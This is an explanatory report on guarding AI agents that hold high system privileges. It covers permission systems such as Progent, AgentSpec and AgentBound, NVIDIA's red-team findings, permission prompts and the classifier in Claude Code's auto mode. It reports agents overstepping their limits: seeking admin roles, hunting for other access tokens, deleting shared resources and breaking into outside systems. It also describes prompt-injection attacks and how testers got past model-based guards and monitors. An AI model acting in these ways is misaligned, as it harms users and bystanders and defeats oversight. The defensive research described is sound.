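# Safeguards for AI agents with high system privileges

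## How an agent with system access can do harm

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, the software around it carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use agents to write and test code, look after servers, file expenses and deal with customers. This work requires access to real systems, where one wrong action can delete data, publish secrets or bring down a service. Safeguards are the limits, checks and monitors that people use to prevent or contain such damage. Some are part of the model's training, while others are part of the software and computer systems where the agent runs.

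### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a note on permissions and a list of tools the model may call, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs any requested tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the changes they make to the machine often matter more than the final message.

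The harness is the software that runs this cycle. It executes the tool calls, keeps the agent's memory and applies its permissions. The model only produces text, which has no effect on any system until the harness turns some of it into an action. The harness is therefore an obvious place for a guardrail, a check or limit that can stop or change an action before it takes effect. But a guardrail there may not cover every tool. Codex, for example, has a sandbox, a closed-off space that restricts which files and networks a command can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that the user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

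The harm an agent can do also depends on where it runs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out that the same agent can reach different data, with different stakes, on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

The usual methods for restricting ordinary programs fit agents badly. The developer of a phone app can declare in advance which permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check that declaration against the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no fixed program to review, because it in effect writes a new one for every request. In their example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project, which requires write access to a single comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs no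 write access. Nobody could have listed the permissions for either task before the user made the request.

### What makes privileges high

An agent's privileges are everything its tools and credentials allow it to read, change, run or send. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof that the agent may act. Six cyber security agencies from five countries state in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce. They give the invented example of a procurement agent with broad access to a firm's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

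Access to a shell, the interface through which a user types commands to a computer, is the broadest privilege in common use. NVIDIA's security testers spent six months attacking AI agents, and NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* ranks the ability to run arbitrary code as the highest-impact risk in an agent that others can reach. Banning dangerous commands gives limited protection, because developers constantly run commands that install packages or start test suites, and installing a package that an attacker controls amounts to running whatever the attacker wrote. Removing the shell does not eliminate the risk either, because an agent that can only write files can still alter a start-up or configuration file that another program will later execute.

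Network access lets a problem on one machine spread beyond it, since data can leave and an attacker can open a direct connection back in. Write access to production data, the live records on which a business runs, makes errors serious and sometimes permanent. The power to change permissions may be the most far-reaching privilege, because an agent that holds it can grant itself the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee of the company asked for read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to get a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check blocked it.

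### A leak made of routine steps

An agent with high privileges can do harm without making a dramatic error. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) begins with an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and send the summary to the team. The agent looks up customer records in the company's database, where the feedback is stored. It reads customers' emails, which contain personal details, and saves the material to a working file, as an analyst would. It then sends the summary through an external email service, but the message also includes the raw customer data, so the company leaks personal records.

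A reviewer who saw these steps one at a time would probably approve each of them, because the task requires reading the feedback, a working file is harmless, and the user asked for the email. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's formal account, every action in a run can be "safe, given its immediate context" while the trajectory, the whole sequence of actions and observations, still breaks a safety rule. They conclude that checking single steps cannot detect this kind of failure.

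When an agent leaks customer data by email, a check that sees only which tool the agent called and where the message is going cannot catch the leak at the last step. A check that also read the body of the email and could recognise customer data might catch it. The paper acknowledges that its own monitor may make the opposite mistake and count a summary without sensitive details as a leak, because it cannot see whether the agent removed them before sending.

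### Four sources of harm

An agent could send the same email for quite different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automated check in the company's coding agent, distinguishes four.

The agent may simply make a mistake. It might attach the working file because it thinks the file contains only the summary, or assume a mailing list is internal when a supplier is on it. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

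An overeager action is a step beyond what the user authorised, taken to finish the user's own task. For example, if the company's mail server rejects a large attachment, an agent might upload the file to a public sharing site and send the team a link. In one logged case, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In another, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. Anthropic notes that such behaviour is hard to spot because there is no hostile reasoning to find, and it looks like good problem-solving that went past a boundary. Overeager actions can also harm bystanders. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes a booking assistant that removed another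 gym customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The feedback task is highly vulnerable because the agent reads text written by strangers. One customer's email could tell the agent to forward the whole file to an outside address. A blanket rule against outside instructions would stop the agent from working, because it needs some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation also changes an agent's behaviour, and must do so for the agent to learn how to use the tool.

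Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own against its instructions. In that case, the agent would send the records because doing so served an aim the user never gave it. In March 2026 Anthropic said that it did not see this in practice. By September, after four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic had described the conduct as misaligned, citing recklessness and biased reasoning, but it found no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Conduct that the developer classes as misalignment can therefore closely resemble an extreme form of overeager action.

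An agent can also do harm by obeying someone who is not entitled to give the order, a possibility that Anthropic's list leaves out. The six agencies describe a software-update agent that has write access across a company's file systems. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider had no authority over them. NVIDIA's testers found a real-world version of this problem, and it was the most common failure they saw. Agents held one employee's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network.

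### A rough account of expected harm

A simple product helps to show where each safeguard does its work:

expected harm per run = n × p × q × L

Here n is the number of consequential actions in the run, p is the chance that any one of them is harmful, q is the chance that nothing stops a harmful action, and L is the loss when one gets through. Anthropic's coding agent has a workable way to decide which actions are consequential. File reads and searches run without a check. Edits inside the project folder do too, because the user can review them afterwards in the version history. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine are checked.

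In a hypothetical example, a run contains 20 consequential actions, one in 1,000 actions is harmful, the guardrails miss one harmful action in five, and a typical loss is $50,000. The expected harm is 20 × 0.001 × 0.2 × $50,000, or $200 per run. Although this may be tolerable for a single run, a company that makes 1,000 runs a month would have four incidents a month on average.

| Term | What lowers it |
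|---|---|
| n, consequential actions | Fewer tools and narrower permissions; an agent without an email tool cannot send the email |
| p, chance that an action is harmful | Better training, risk awareness in the agent, clearer tools, warnings about suspicious text |
| q, chance that nothing stops it | Review by people or other models, threshold-based responses, predictive monitoring |
| L, size of the loss | Isolation, short-lived credentials, backups, early shutdown |

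Agents' errors vary widely in severity. Anthropic grades the severity of agents' actions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A safeguard that doesn't make errors less frequent can still greatly reduce harm by making them less severe.

The formula treats actions as independent, with the same chance of harm whatever the agent did earlier. That assumption fails in the feedback task. An email sent before the agent has read anything cannot leak any records, but the same email three steps later can leak the whole file. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's simulated runs, agents at the lowest of five risk levels never went straight to a violation on their next step, while agents one level up did so 13 per cent of the time. Part of this gap follows from the study's rules, which count nothing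 as a violation until the agent has had contact with sensitive data, though real leaks require that contact too. An estimate of p from actions inspected one by one would miss this dependence, but an average over many complete runs would account for it.

The chance that an agent takes a harmful action and the chance that a monitor misses it can also rise together. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the September cases, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation. That faulty argument accompanied the harmful actions and also hid them from the monitor, so multiplying the average rate of harmful actions by the average rate of misses would understate the risk.

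The formula is even less reliable when there are attackers. A check that is right 99 per cent of the time may work well against random errors, but Christodorescu and colleagues stress that attackers can exploit the remaining 1 per cent. An attacker who finds an input that works can reuse it, so q is close to 1 for that attacker.

### Capability, willingness and external safeguards

Three separate things keep these numbers down, and people discussing AI safety often confuse them. Capability is how well a model completes difficult tasks. Willingness to stay within its authority is whether the model avoids steps that would work but that nobody approved. External safeguards are the permissions, checks and monitors that apply regardless of how the model tends to behave.

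Greater capability raises some terms in the formula and lowers others. A more capable agent should be less likely to misread a mailing list, which lowers p. But people also give it longer tasks and wider access, which raises n and L, and it may find more ways around an obstacle. Anthropic expects the risks from misread intentions and prompt injection to grow as agents improve and businesses trust them with more.

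An agent's willingness to do harm can change while its capability stays the same. Anthropic reran parts of one of the September cases with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its model Claude Opus 4.7 was as able to attack as before but went ahead significantly less often. India's cyber security agency drew on the same distinction when it said that agents under test, which had the necessary skill, "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks" (The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says*, 2026).

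External safeguards are attractive because they need not depend on either property. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents. It also maintains that a model should behave well when the other layers fail, as they did in each incident because somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

A company's view of which of the three matters most affects what it does in practice. A company that relies on the model would wait for a better one before granting access to production systems, while a company that relies on external safeguards would spend money on permissions and checks now. Companies must also choose when to intervene. In the feedback task, a threshold-based response could stop the agent when it tries to send a message that contains customer records. Predictive monitoring would estimate the chance of a leak once the agent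 had read the records and saved the file, and could step in before the agent tried to send an email. Intervening earlier leaves more room to prevent the loss, but it will also interrupt some agents that were about to send a summary containing no customer records.

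## Permissions and isolation enforced outside the model

An agent's request to send an email or delete a file passes through several pieces of software before it takes effect, and each can refuse it. Operators use these checks to apply least privilege, the long-standing security principle of giving a program only the access its current task needs. Since nobody can list an agent's needs in advance, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) for a new authorization decision at every tool call, when software can compare the user's identity, the permission granted and the content that prompted the action.

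### One email, from proposal to delivery

Suppose the customer-feedback agent has finished its summary. The model proposes a call to the email tool, with a recipient, a body and an attached file.

The harness must first establish whom the agent is acting for. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the user through the company that runs the agent to the agent, its sub-agents and the tool. An agent can hold a valid credential and still act for someone who has no right to the result, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. An identity check stops an employee from using the agent to read records he could not open himself, but it does not protect against mistakes the agent makes for an authorized user.

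The caller's identity can also be lost before a request reaches the tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A separate program, the tool server, receives the agent's request and carries it out. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that the server holds the credentials and that the databases behind it receive operations only from the server. If the server does not check who is calling, every request reaches the database with the same authority.

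In the policy check, which comes next, software outside the model compares the tool's name and arguments with a set of written rules. It refuses an email to an address that no rule allows, whether a hidden instruction or an honest error led the model to that address. But the check enforces only what its rules specify, so a rule about recipients doesn't restrict what the message contains.

If the rules permit the email, sending it still requires logging in to the mail service. It is safest if the agent never holds the password. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a design in which a separate custodian program keeps the credentials, confirms that the user approved the specific operation, and then performs it. A credential that permits only sending and expires within minutes also limits what a thief could do with it.

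The tool's own code then runs in a sandbox. If the email tool is malicious, the sandbox can block its access to keys stored elsewhere on the machine. Finally, a network filter checks the destination of outgoing connections. A filter that allows connections only to the company's mail server would block an upload to a public file-sharing site, even if the policy check had failed to detect that a script was uploading data. But because the filter checks only the destination, it would let raw customer records through to the mail server just as it would a clean summary.

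The later layers have less information about the purpose of an action. For example, the policy check can use the recipient's name, but the network filter has only an address. But the later layers cover actions that never appeared as a recognisable tool call.

### Levels of least privilege

An operator can restrict an agent at several levels, and being strict at one does not make up for being lax at another.

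| Level | What the operator restricts | Setting for the feedback agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools exist for the agent at all | Database search and email, but no shell |
| Calls | When, and how often, it may use a tool | One email per task, after the search |
| Arguments | The values it may pass to a tool | Only the feedback team's address |
| Data | What it may read, and where that may go | Comments without names or contact details |
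| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A proofreading sub-agent gets the draft and no database access |

Restricting whole tools is the easiest and crudest option. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that removed every tool a language model classified as unnecessary for the task. The filter did worse than rules that also restricted the arguments passed to each tool, because it could only remove a tool, which broke some tasks, or leave it fully open to an attacker.

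Restrictions on data are harder to state because an agent can reach the same goal in different ways. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant preparing a report can process the records on the company's machines or send them to an outside service. Permission to read the records does not include permission to disclose them to that service, so the permissions the task needs depend on which method the assistant chooses. For delegation, some systems issue cryptographic tokens whose scope can be narrowed but not widened as one agent passes them to another. However, a language model may have chosen the original scope, and could have chosen badly.

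Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. To leak customer records, an agent needs both access to them and a way to send them out. An agent that can read the records and email outsiders can therefore do what the feedback agent did. The number of combinations grows quickly, since 10 permissions form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, not counting sequences of three or more. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time misses most of the ways the agent could use them.

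Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined permissions, which they call aggregation bounds, as one of the field's two main unresolved gaps. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes a partial solution, a system called Bounded Agents that records each session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee holds only if people write adequate restrictions and the system approves or rejects actions one at a time. The second condition is a poor fit for agents that work in parallel.

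### Progent: permission rules for every call

Progent sits between the agent and its tools and applies permissions at the level of arguments. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for calls that the rule blocks. Conditions can compare values, test whether a value is on a list, measure a list's length or match a text pattern. For the feedback agent, one rule might read:

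```
allow send_email when {
  to == "feedback-team@company.example" and
  attachments.length == 0 and
  not (body match ".*@.*")
}
```

The third condition blocks any message whose body contains an @ sign, a crude way to detect customers' email addresses. This rule would stop a hidden instruction to forward the records to a stranger. It would also stop the accidental leak if the raw data included an email address. Customers' names and complaint details would still get through, and the rule would block a harmless summary that quoted the company's own support address.

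Progent checks every tool call before it runs. It collects the rules for the requested tool and applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to finish the task. A rule can instead end the run or ask the user.

A language model writes the first version of the policy from the user's instructions, before the agent has read any outside text. The same model can then propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list contained in an email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy must permit more. But one of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox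 to an attacker, and this instruction reaches the policy-writing model through the same channel as the legitimate to-do list.

Progent separates the two kinds of change with a mathematical test. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P blocks. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Everything else is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions about numbers and text, makes the decision by searching for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. The language model can propose a bad change, but it has no say in how Progent classifies it. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between one approval and the next, a property that the paper calls monotonic confinement.

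Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the share from 70.3 per cent to 3.9 per cent. They report that success on ordinary tasks stayed close to its level without Progent on both benchmarks.

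In these main tests, however, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent therefore mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, and barely tests the solver's guarantee, which depends on somebody refusing bad expansions. The first policy alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person with good security awareness reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have few requests to answer, at least on tasks as short as these.

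Progent also helped agents that already resisted attacks well. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without it and 0.5 per cent with it. Progent cannot stop attacks that use only actions the task permits, such as booking a hotel. The researchers therefore removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent also does not prevent false or harmful text in the agent's reply to the user.

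### AgentSpec: rules with triggers

Unlike Progent, which blocks actions unless a rule permits them, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets an action go ahead unless a rule intervenes, so its rules list known dangers. Each rule names a trigger, a set of checks and a response. In one of the paper's examples, a money transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider its plan. AgentSpec can test its rules before an action runs, after it returns a result, and when the agent declares the task finished.

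The checks are small programs, which makes the rules flexible. An AgentSpec check could look up whether a database table contains personal data before the feedback agent emails anything from it. But the rule is then only as reliable as the check's code.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent with 750 risky requests in 25 categories, and report that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe code. Their category counts total 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79 per cent. The share passes 90 per cent only when two categories are excluded because the agent's code lacked the flaw that the request had asked for. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs, about one in six, to be harmless. The coding tests used only risky requests, and a much higher proportion of alarms could be false in ordinary programming work, where almost all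 code is harmless.

A second experiment did measure how the rules affected ordinary tasks. Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Evaluating the rules took a few milliseconds, so this fall was their main drawback.

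### Confining tool servers

Progent and AgentSpec check what the agent asks a tool to do. They offer less protection when the tool's own code misbehaves, and tool servers commonly run with all the privileges of the user who started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts an approach from Android phones. Each server comes with a manifest, a list of the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The user limits each capability to a particular folder or web address. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access.

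In one experiment, researchers wrote a server that tries to steal a private login key, and found that either network or file restrictions were enough to stop the theft. Run normally, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file restrictions in place, it could not read the key. In another test, a maps server secretly assembled the address of an attacker's machine from character codes. The container blocked the connection because it allowed only the genuine maps address.

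AgentBound blocked all nine of the tested attacks that tried to use system resources the user had not granted. It did not stop attacks that needed only the permissions already granted. In one, the description of a clock tool contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments through another account, which required only connections the payment tool was allowed to make. AgentBound's container added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few hundred milliseconds when a server started.

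A language model can write most of the manifests. Bühler and colleagues sent generated manifests to the developers of 96 popular servers and report an accuracy of 80.9 per cent, which matches 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, but 74 per cent of the developers never replied. A more informative comparison, covering 48 servers, found that the generated manifests agreed with ones two of the researchers wrote by hand on 787 of 816 entries. Most of the differences were capabilities that the generator had left out. If the system blocks whatever the manifest omits, these omissions break a tool but do not expose the user.

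### What NVIDIA's testers found

NVIDIA's security testers kept finding the same four weaknesses, whatever harness the agent used. Agents answered people they should have ignored, had tools that could run arbitrary code, had no limits on outgoing connections, and could read passwords and keys in plain text.

Agents could often reach secrets because developers had followed conventional good practice. Developers commonly put secrets in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a running program, to keep them out of files. This is reasonable while only the company's own code runs there, but an agent that can execute commands can print them. The testers also found access tokens in code repositories, configuration files and command histories. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a separate secrets manager and giving the agent only short-lived tokens with narrow permissions,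 which the operator revokes when the task ends.

Most teams had tried to manage these risks by instructing the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, and some had added a second model to judge its inputs or outputs. The testers regularly got past both. Often they only had to say that they were debugging the system or that they were administrators. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its machine. In other cases, they escalated their requests gradually or hid an attack inside routine work such as installing a package. NVIDIA argues that any control that relies on a language model's judgement inherits the model's unreliability, and that fixed controls outside the model should therefore be the first line of defence.

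The testers' difficulties support this. Where a network filter was in place, they had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. But a fixed control on one channel left others open. In some cases, when the filter stopped the testers from sending credentials out over the network, they persuaded the agent to type them into the chat instead.

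These are one skilled team's experiences, so they show what a determined attacker can do, not how often attacks succeed. *Tether* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison between a monitor with formal rules and the classifier that reviews actions in Anthropic's coding agent. The classifier sometimes reached different verdicts on the same recorded run, and most of its false alarms blocked file edits that the task description had explicitly allowed. A formal rule gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong, which makes its mistakes easier to find and correct.

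### Who writes the rules

Fixed enforcement makes security depend less on the model and more on whoever writes the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. It adds that people make errors when they write rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's output may lead the automatic updates to loosen the rules. The solver shows when an update would do this, but that does little to protect a user who approves every request.

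Rules written by language models can be too literal or too broad. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from examples, the rules caught 87 per cent of risky code in new cases. Some of the misses came from overly literal rules. For example, a rule meant to protect critical system files might recognise only the files named in the examples. An overly broad rule, meant to prevent accidents with liquids, banned a household robot from pouring anything, even water for a houseplant.

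Even a carefully written rule can do little to restrict a general-purpose tool. A rule for an email tool can inspect the recipient, but a shell takes a single argument, a line of text that may contain an entire program, and the same effect can be written in countless ways. AgentSpec's checks on code look for suspicious content in the source text. A program can easily hide an address from that kind of check by assembling it only while it runs, as the maps server shows. For agents with a shell, most of the protection therefore has to come from the sandbox, the network filter and narrow credentials, which restrict effects however the agent produces them.

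Sandboxes can fail too. A flaw in the operating system or in the software that creates AgentBound's container could let a program escape. Operators also misconfigure sandboxes, as happened in Anthropic's four incidents, or open a gap so that a blocked task can proceed. A sandbox protects only what is outside it, so it will not protect a production database that a company places inside for the agent to work on.

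### False alarms

A strict rule also interrupts legitimate work. The most widely applicable measurement comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, who tested whether rules about the order of events could catch attacks on agents. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval earlier in the run before a certain kind of risky action. One can write the rule for destructive actions as

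for every action a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time

Kekatos and colleagues applied these rules to recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 22.0 to 37.8 per cent). The researchers conclude that this is too many false alarms for automatic blocking, and suggest using such rules to select runs for human review.

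Much of the problem arose because AgentDojo does not record approvals. No run could satisfy the condition, so each rule raised an alarm for every action of a certain type. In the banking tasks the rules caught 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and fired on 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because paying bills and stealing money both involve transfers. In the travel tasks, which seldom involve payments, the figures were 16.5 and 11.1 per cent. The 29.3 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of what a company would see if its systems logged approvals properly. It also measures alarms rather than failed tasks, and a task could still succeed if the agent recovered from a block or a user quickly approved the action.

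More specific rules can use the history of a run, for example by requiring that the recipient of a payment came from a trusted source. Kekatos and colleagues found that these rules were better at distinguishing attacks from normal work, but attackers can also write to the history. One planted line of text defeated a simple version of the check in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs that it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each recipient to the specific lookup that produced it fixed this weakness without adding false alarms.

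### Changes between the check and the action

A permission can be correct when the software checks it and wrong a moment later. The feedback agent might confirm that a mailing list contains only employees, but someone could add an outside supplier before the email goes out. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. Agents make it worse because a model may take seconds or minutes to plan while other people and programs keep working.

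Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the problem on sixteen operations of the kind agents perform on company infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. In a database test, they made another program's change land between the check and the write. An agent that checked first and then wrote in a separate step made an unsafe change in 45.5 per cent of trials, the same rate as writing without a check.

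The remedy is to check and write in a single step that nothing can interrupt, but the choice of check matters greatly. One guard blocked the write if anything in the system had changed. It prevented every unsafe write but also blocked every harmless change in the test. A guard that checked only the record's version number blocked 80 per cent of the harmless changes, because even adding an unimportant note to the record changes that number. A third guard checked the condition that made the action safe, such as whether the file had passed validation. It blocked none of the harmless changes and let the agent complete 74.4 per cent of all attempts safely, compared with 38.1 per cent for the version-number guard.

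Relying on the model to supply version numbers created a further risk. Some models gave a different number from the one they had been shown, and occasionally the wrong number matched the record's version after a dangerous change. In tests with three small models, using the model's number led to unsafe writes in 4.9 per cent of decisions. There were none when the harness itself tracked what the agent had read.

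The guard that tested conditions did well only on conditions listed in its rules. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the rules did not mention, including some that depended on information stored outside the record, and the guard let all five through.

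## Review of actions by people and by other models

A reviewer can compare a proposed action with what the user asked for and catch some hazards that no fixed rule covers. The reviewer may be the user, who approves or rejects the action before it runs, or a second language model that decides automatically. Some reviewers judge one action at a time, while others read the whole trajectory.

### Permission prompts

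A permission prompt pauses the agent's loop while the harness shows the user the model's proposed action and waits for an answer. Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user can approve one action or tell the program to stop asking about that kind of command. If a script runs Claude Code with nobody there to answer, the harness refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule already allows it.

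In the feedback example, the prompt might show the recipient, the message and the name of the attached file. A user who opened the file would find the customer records and refuse, but one who only glanced at the recipient would probably approve.

Users approve nearly every approval prompt. Anthropic reported a rate of 93 per cent in March 2026 and 97 per cent in August. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of prompts if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of individual actions. This difference is weak evidence of carelessness too, because a user may reject a safe plan if they prefer another design.

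By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would often have had no review at all.

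Approval prompts give users little reason to stay attentive. Each one interrupts other work, and if one action in 1,000 is harmful, approving without reading saves time and almost never causes visible harm. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research on privacy fatigue, which found that people grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them.

Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most offered a choice between frequent approval prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could hardly inspect or control. Users could not always tell which of the two was in use. In one test, Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had set that tool to "Needs approval". Users may therefore believe they are making decisions that a model is making for them.

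### How well people catch dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how well people review permission prompts. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

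The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' misses, since most testers approved the dangerous command even at the start.

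The human testers also missed most of the dangerous commands that auto mode let through, stopping only 6 of 116. Requiring both reviewers to approve each command would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A company that adds routine human prompts to an automatic reviewer may gain very little from them.

Developers might do better on their own systems, where a mistake would harm them. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the test and does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. It also does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. These weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain, but their effect would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

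### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It separately screens what the agent reads and what the agent tries to do.

The first check is a probe that scans tool results, such as web pages, files and command output, before they reach the agent. If some text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning that directs the agent back to the user's request. For example, a customer's email with a hidden instruction to forward the whole file would arrive with a warning attached. The agent still receives the email, so it could propose a harmful action, but the warning makes this less likely.

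When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules. It suspends any rule broad enough to approve arbitrary code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip review. Most actions then go to the classifier, a separate language model that decides whether each may run, though file reads and project edits can skip this review. According to the current documentation, the classifier also reviews writes to certain protected files inside the project.

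The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage gives the model the same material with a new final instruction to reason carefully in writing before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Claude Code uses written reasoning only for the rest.

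### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and the standing instructions in a project file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code removes all the agent's messages to the user and all tool results from the classifier's input.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because they can contain persuasive but false justifications, such as a claim that the user has implicitly approved a deletion. It withholds tool results to keep hostile text in web pages and files away from the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

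These omissions also remove useful evidence. If an agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the number came from a database or the agent made it up. In the feedback agent's case, the classifier could recognise customer records in the body of an email, because the body is part of the tool call. But if a script had copied the records into an attached file, the classifier might have only the file's name as evidence.

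Delegation requires extra checks because a sub-agent treats the main agent's instruction as if it were the user's request. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user wanted. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the sub-agent's report but attaches a warning.

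### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task, and it usually finds one. If the classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code denies the action. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The user cannot change either limit.

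Unattended runs have no such fallback. Anthropic said in March that Claude Code would end an unattended run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code still blocks the action but continues working, so a company that wants repeated blocks to stop an unattended agent must set this up itself.

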